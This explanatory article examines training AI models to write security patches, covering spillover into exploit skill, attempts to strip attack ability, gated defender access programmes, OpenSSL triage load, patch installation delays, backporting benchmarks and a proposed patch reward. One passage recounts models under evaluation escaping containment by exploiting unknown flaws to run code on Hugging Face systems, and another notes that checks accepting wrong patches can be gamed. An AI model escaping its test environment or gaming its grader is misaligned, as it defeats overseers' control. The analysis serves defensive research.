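
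The researchers then trained open models to imitate successful repairs. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, improved from 58.0% to 72.7% on SEC-bench, which grades repairs only by replaying the original proof. On PatchEval, which covers other programming languages, its score under the stricter of two criteria rose from 12.2% to 14.8%. The main results include no test of attacking skill.

Their analysis does suggest one way spillover could occur. Before training, the 12B model tested its edits to code on 20.7% of tasks. Afterwards it did so on 82.7%, while its success rate when it tested them hardly changed. So this model improved by learning to check its work, a habit that would also help with exploits.

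*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Qwen 3.5 on triggering flaws, patching them and answering security questions. The model's score on CyberGym, which measures only the ability to trigger flaws, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Because training combined all three kinds of task, this result does not show how much the patching tasks contributed.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) offers some evidence against spillover from ordinary coding. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to resolve software issues, did worse on capture-the-flag challenges than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers conclude that skills such as debugging don't transfer to security tasks. But SWE-agent-LM is based on the Coder version of Qwen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training. The result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview, unless transfer appears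 only in more capable models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber most resembles the exploitation run in the experiment. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws and develop exploits. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws. It did worse on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploit test, within the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI published no patching score, so it is unknown how the extra training affected defence.

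TestingCatalog reports that in the previous generation, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5, and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, against 63.1%. SEC-bench Pro also tests whether models can trigger flaws, although it shares a name with the patching benchmark.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also shows why refusals should be measured separately from capability. OpenAI asked its models for help with advanced attack tasks, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Sol scored well on exploit tests, so its low figure mostly reflects its training to refuse.

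### Trying to remove the attacking skill

If spillover is unavoidable, a developer might try to reduce attacking skill separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented with this while training Opus 4.7. The model was less capable at security tasks than Mythos Preview, but the report does not show how much of the difference came from these efforts. Opus 4.7 was still the best patcher of the three Claude models that Le and colleagues tested, so these efforts did not prevent progress in patching.

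Another approach is to remove attack material before training. The developer of Beam filtered out collections of exploits, malware code and descriptions of how attackers operate, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's ability to attack without help as competent but clearly limited. Measuring how much the filtering contributed would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

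Researchers have also tried to switch off one field of knowledge inside a finished model. In *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), a strong intervention aimed at cybersecurity had only 36% of the effect of comparable interventions for biology and chemistry. Part of the difference arose because the model knew fewer of the cybersecurity answers to begin with, which left less for the intervention to remove. The paper therefore does not conclude that security knowledge is inseparable from other knowledge. Its test also measured answers to questions, and a model that lost some factual knowledge could still be able to work out an exploit from the code.

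### The case for teaching models to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should deliberately develop attacking skill. Its argument starts with the cost of an attack. A sophisticated exploit used to take months of expert work, so attackers concentrated on valuable targets or used simple attacks on everyone else. An AI agent can try thousands of targets cheaply, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail, including from software that was never worth attacking by hand. For example, if each attempt costs $2 and one in 200 succeeds, the attacker breaks even at $400 per success.

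Zhuo and colleagues also argue that developers cannot prevent these attacks by restricting their own models. Filtering the training data does not stop a model from reasoning its way to an exploit, and an attacker who runs an open model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. They conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable. In their view, defenders need to find flaws and also predict which ones attackers will exploit and how. They therefore want benchmarks that cover whole attacks, and agents that learn by practising in realistic environments.

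To keep the resulting agents under control, they propose three safeguards:

1. Developers test each version of an attacking agent and assign it to a release tier, which determines where it may run.
2. The agents work only in audited copies of real systems, isolated from the internet, with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.
3. Developers use the agents' findings to train separate models that only detect, explain and repair flaws, and release those models instead.

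The strongest objection to Zhuo and colleagues' proposal comes from their own paper. The proposal depends on keeping attacking agents gated, but the paper criticizes existing protections on the grounds that "even gated models can leak" and that others can copy or independently recreate them. If the gating fails, attackers could use the stronger agents that defenders developed.

This criticism is mainly about models that many people can use, and a model confined to one isolated test system should be easier to protect than a public service. A leak also does less additional harm if attackers would soon develop the same skill anyway. But an attacking agent may be skilled enough to escape the environment meant to contain it. Lbath and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which models under evaluation found a series of unknown flaws and used them to run code on the systems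 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The third safeguard raises the question of spillover again, because a model trained on the findings would probably learn to reproduce flaws, a skill used in both patching and exploiting. Zhuo and colleagues expect the released models to learn from attacks without acquiring an attacker's abilities, but until this is tested, the claim that the models are safe to release is an assumption. The three-way experiment could test it by adding a fourth copy, trained only on the repairs and tests that result from an attacker's work.

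There is better evidence that attackers help defenders in practice. Pahwa and colleagues' defender learned more from an attacker that kept improving than from a fixed one. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protections. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also says the model found more than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. But none of these results requires the same model to find a flaw and write the patch.

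### Giving defenders access first

If a developer can't separate the defensive skill from the attacking skill, it can still choose who gets the model first. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which initially gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of important technology companies and open-source developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's skill at building exploits was a main reason for this decision. Anthropic wanted the group to secure the most important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

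The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts and how much defenders can repair in that time. Suppose the restricted model finds 1,000 flaws that a public model will also find six months later. If developers fix 20 a week, they will have fixed about 520 when the lead ends, and attackers can use the other 480. Attackers can also use the fixed flaws against anyone who has not installed the fixes by then.

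Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run and compare language models to fuzzers. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, but projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to secure open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds inputs that trigger flaws, while Mythos Preview can also build the exploit. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

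OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks on security work, including finding flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber for developing and testing exploits. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their activity and makes them accept legal limits on use. It also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys from September 2026.

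Blue and Red access differ mainly in which requests the models will carry out. Even with Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of the requests in OpenAI's refusal test. A defender who needs a patch may never notice this limit, but one who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable would need Red access. Axios reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from advanced models.

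Selective access leaves out defenders who are hard to identify or too small to apply. Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap attacks to reach obscure and poorly maintained software, whose owners are least likely to be in such a programme. These owners still benefit when someone with access fixes a library they use. OpenAI is also expanding access through security companies that already serve many organizations (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic lets verified practitioners request adjusted safeguards (*Defense at the pace threats now demand*).

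The lead may already be short for the simpler attacking skills. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, can trigger most of the software flaws that CyberGym tests. But its ExploitGym score of 17.8 is less than half of the 39.5% reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber, although the developers may have run the test differently. On these figures, restricted access mainly limits who can build exploits, which is the skill least necessary for patching.

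## OpenSSL and the time from a reported flaw to an installed fix

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if somebody checks what it finds, releases a fix and installs it. This work can increase quickly. In 2025, the security address for OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed bug, received about nine reports and enquiries a month. The number has since risen to as many as 70 a month, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine.

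### 400 reports and 43 vulnerabilities

OpenSSL received just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, and 43 of them led to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Some of the others were still correct, since a report can describe a known problem or a real error that hardly affects security. But an engineer had to read each one and try to reproduce it. OpenSSL notes that showing something can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can. This also makes patches hard to grade, because the grader has to show that the patched code can't be exploited.

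Better patch writing would therefore remove only part of the work. Suppose assessing a report takes four hours and writing and testing a fix takes 15. The 400 reports then take 1,600 hours and the 43 fixes take 645. A model that wrote perfect fixes instantly would save 29% of the total time.

A model that sorted the reports could save more time. If it misjudged 10% of the real vulnerabilities and 10% of the other reports, it would forward about 39 of the 43 vulnerabilities and 36 of the other 357 reports. Engineers who read only those 75 would save about 1,300 hours, or 58%, but they would miss four real vulnerabilities. A project could reduce that risk by using the model to decide which reports to read first instead of which to reject.

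Some organizations have stopped paying for reports of flaws. On 1 October 2026, Google paused rewards for product flaws in its own open-source software, such as the Go programming language. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Google blaming a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google still pays for security improvements through its Patch Rewards Program and has promised an update on the paused rewards in early 2027.

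Rewards in the paused scheme ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). If a model can write a report for $2, the report is worth sending for even the lowest reward when it has more than a 2% chance of being valid. DARPA's contest made doubtful patches worth submitting at similar odds, but a wrong patch at least reduced the team's score, whereas a wrong report mostly burdens the maintainers, the developers who look after the project.

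Valid findings also add to the workload. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for several open-source projects, has also paused its payouts. In Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports, says the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them has shifted.

That capacity is hard to expand. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a 2024 Tidelift survey in which half of the maintainers said they were underpaid or unpaid, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. In March 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million for open-source security, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

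### One report from arrival to installation

Suppose a researcher reports that a malformed certificate makes a library read past the end of its memory. The table shows what happens from that report until a company has installed the fix.

| Step | What a model could shorten | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Searching for duplicates and known problems | Deciding whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability |
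| Reproduction | Building the affected version and writing a proof of vulnerability | Deciding what to do when the proof fails |
| Fix | Finding the cause and writing the patch | Choosing the right behaviour where the code leaves it open |
| Review | Running tests and searching for bypasses | Approving the change |
| Release | Adapting the fix to older versions | Deciding when and how to disclose the flaw |
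| Installation | Finding affected applications and testing the update | Accepting the risk and scheduling the change |

Training models on patches would mostly shorten the time it takes to write a fix. A person will still need to review each patch as long as a third of a strong model's patches that stop the crash fail the maintainers' tests.

Triage may be a better target in the short term. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has complained that researchers using the same AI tools repeatedly report the same flaws to its security list. In TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026), Jamie Thomas of IBM argues that maintainers should use AI to filter out duplicate and invalid reports and identify urgent ones.

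### How long installation takes

According to Kumari, a report by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat cites an average of 54.81 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws in applications and their programming interfaces. The report also cites a finding that half of the flaws in third-party code were still open after 358 days.

The average comes from Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), which draws on security assessments at hundreds of organizations. The half-life comes from Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which is based on Veracode's scans of 1.6 million applications. The two figures differ so much partly because they cover different flaws. An average time to fix may also leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which a half-life must include.

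All of these companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Edgescan and Veracode sell security testing, and IBM and Red Hat sell *Lightwell*, a Red Hat subscription that supplies fixes to customers who can't easily upgrade.

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, studied how organizations patched flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch such a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations had fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. Its data ends in October 2025, before the recent surge in flaws found by AI.

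Qualys, a security vendor that supplied data to Verizon, found that 35% of installations with such a flaw were still vulnerable 28 days after the US government listed the flaw as exploited. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. That median is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each installation separately and Verizon counts a flaw as patched only when an organization has fixed it everywhere.

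Companies often delay installing fixes because an update might break something. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, 28% gave this as the reason for postponing fixes, and 22% said they lacked time. These figures appear in *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), an OpenSSF guest post by the head of ActiveState, which helped pay for the survey. If fear of breakage is the main cause of delay, training a model to preserve a program's behaviour when it writes patches could also speed up installation, provided users come to trust those patches.

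The work of installing a fix also grows with the number of users. IBM and Red Hat modelled a flaw in JAXB, a tool for exchanging data between Java programs, and estimated that 285,000 applications might need a fix. If each company worked separately, this would take 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours per application. Making the update easier to test could save time on every application, whereas writing the JAXB patch faster would save time only once.

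### What a published patch gives away

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If the developers of `get_value` release a version that changes `index < len` to `index >= 0 && index < len`, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one accepts negative indexes and can attack systems that still run it. Models make this comparison easier. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, wrote exploits from published fixes.

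Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch for it is released. Google's researchers found that in 2018 the first known exploitation came an average of 63 days after the fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which means that, on average, exploitation began before the fix was available.

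This average doesn't show how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after seeing its patch. If attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average would be −7 days, even though users of the second program had more than two weeks to update. Attacks also continue after a patch appears. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix came out, and three more did afterwards.

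Kutscher (2026) says in *M-Trends 2026* that most breaches in 2025 still resulted from basic human and organizational failures, and does not attribute that year's breaches to AI. An average for 2026 could differ, since models have become much better at writing exploits.

### When faster patch writing helps

The benefit of writing patches faster depends on how long the other steps take. The next table compares two hypothetical cases in which a trained model cuts the time to write a fix from ten days to one. One case is business software that takes 43 days to update, the median Verizon reported, and the other is a program that updates itself.

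| Step | Business software | Self-updating program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assessing the report | 4 days | 1 day |
| Writing the fix | 10 → 1 days | 10 → 1 days |
| Review and release | 10 days | 1 day |
| Installation | 43 days | 1 day |
| Total | 67 → 58 days | 13 → 4 days |
| Reduction | 13% | 69% |

For the business software, halving the installation time would save more than twice as many days as the faster fix. The faster fix also wouldn't shorten the 43 days between release and installation, when attackers can study the patch. If they need five days to build an exploit from it, they have 38 days to use the exploit, with or without the faster fix.

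Writing a patch faster is more valuable if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because each day saved lets careful users protect themselves a day sooner.

A large increase in patches could also slow installation. If it added another 11 days, the rise between Verizon's last two reports, the total for business software would be 69 days, two more than before the model helped. The number of flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly updates rose from 79 in March 2026 to 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Installers' work grows more slowly than the number of fixes, because one update can contain many of them.

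### Moving a fix to older versions

Many users can't install a fix that exists only in the newest version of a program. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that the median software component was 278 days behind its latest major version (ITPro, *Surging third-party risks create software vulnerability headaches for developer teams*, 2026). Maintainers therefore backport important fixes by adapting them to older versions that people still use.

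Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, collected 1,234 backports of C and C++ fixes and tested five tools on them. They took 600 cases from earlier studies and 634 from 2024 or later. A tool's backport counted as successful if it matched the developers' version exactly, or if it had nearly the same structure and passed a manual review. The best tool, PortGPT, is an agent that uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its results on the newer cases depended on how much of the fix had to change:

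| Change needed for the older version | Cases | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 162 | 85.2% |
| A different place in the code | 297 | 74.4% |
| Different names or other small changes | 79 | 49.4% |
| Different logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% |

PortGPT succeeded on 74.1% of fixes that changed one file but only 26.3% of those that changed more than five. No tool succeeded on a fix of more than 500 lines. Newer models would probably do better, but the study did not test any.

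In one case, PortGPT failed to backport a Linux change that GrapheneOS, a version of Android, needed in its older kernel. The original change added a setting to a data structure that the older code lacked, so a correct backport had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions. PortGPT made two edits to a header file, one with a wrong value, and left out all eight edits to the functions. Incomplete changes of this kind accounted for 39% of a sample of 120 failures on the two harder types.

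Yang and colleagues could assemble a working build, a proof of vulnerability and a developers' test for only 45 of the 634 newer cases. In 36 of the 45, PortGPT's backport stopped the proof of vulnerability from working and passed the developers' test. Comparing the backports with the developers' versions also gave 36 successes, but the two methods disagreed on two cases. One backport resembled the developers' version but failed when run, and another worked despite failing the comparison. Letting PortGPT revise its failed backports after seeing the test results raised the total only from 36 to 37.

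Backporting has an advantage as a training task because the original fix shows the model what the developers intended. The 45 runnable cases suggest that building enough environments would still take a lot of work. The workspace would also have to exclude later project history, which may contain the finished backport.

### What a reward could include

A reward for patches could give extra credit for work that saves maintainers time, but only once a patch has passed the checks on security and behaviour. One possible formula for the patches that pass is:

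score = 1 + 0.25 × test + 0.25 × backports − 0.25 × excess size

A patch that fails the checks scores 0. The formula has three adjustments:

- The test score is 1 if the model adds a test that fails on the flawed program and passes on a correctly repaired one, and 0 otherwise. The run on the repaired program screens out faulty tests like those in Rajan's audit.
- The backport score is the share of supported older versions on which the model's adapted fix passes the same checks.
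- Excess size runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much larger the patch is than an audited fix. A penalty on total size would favour a narrow guard near the crash over a longer patch that removes the cause.

An accepted patch scores at least 0.75, so it always beats a rejected one. These adjustments also give the model something to learn from when every patch is correct. If all eight attempts pass the checks and only four include a valid test, GRPO favours those four, other things being equal. But if the checks accept a wrong patch, the extra credit can raise its score above that of a correct one.

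Triage would need its own tasks, built from past reports. If a project used OpenSSL's reports and gave one point for each correct verdict, a model that rejected everything would score 89%. Averaging the success rates on real and invalid reports, as Pahwa and colleagues did for code review, would reduce that model's score to 50%. A grader can check an accepted report by running its proof of vulnerability, but it would have to rely on the maintainers' past decisions for rejected reports, and some of those decisions may be wrong.
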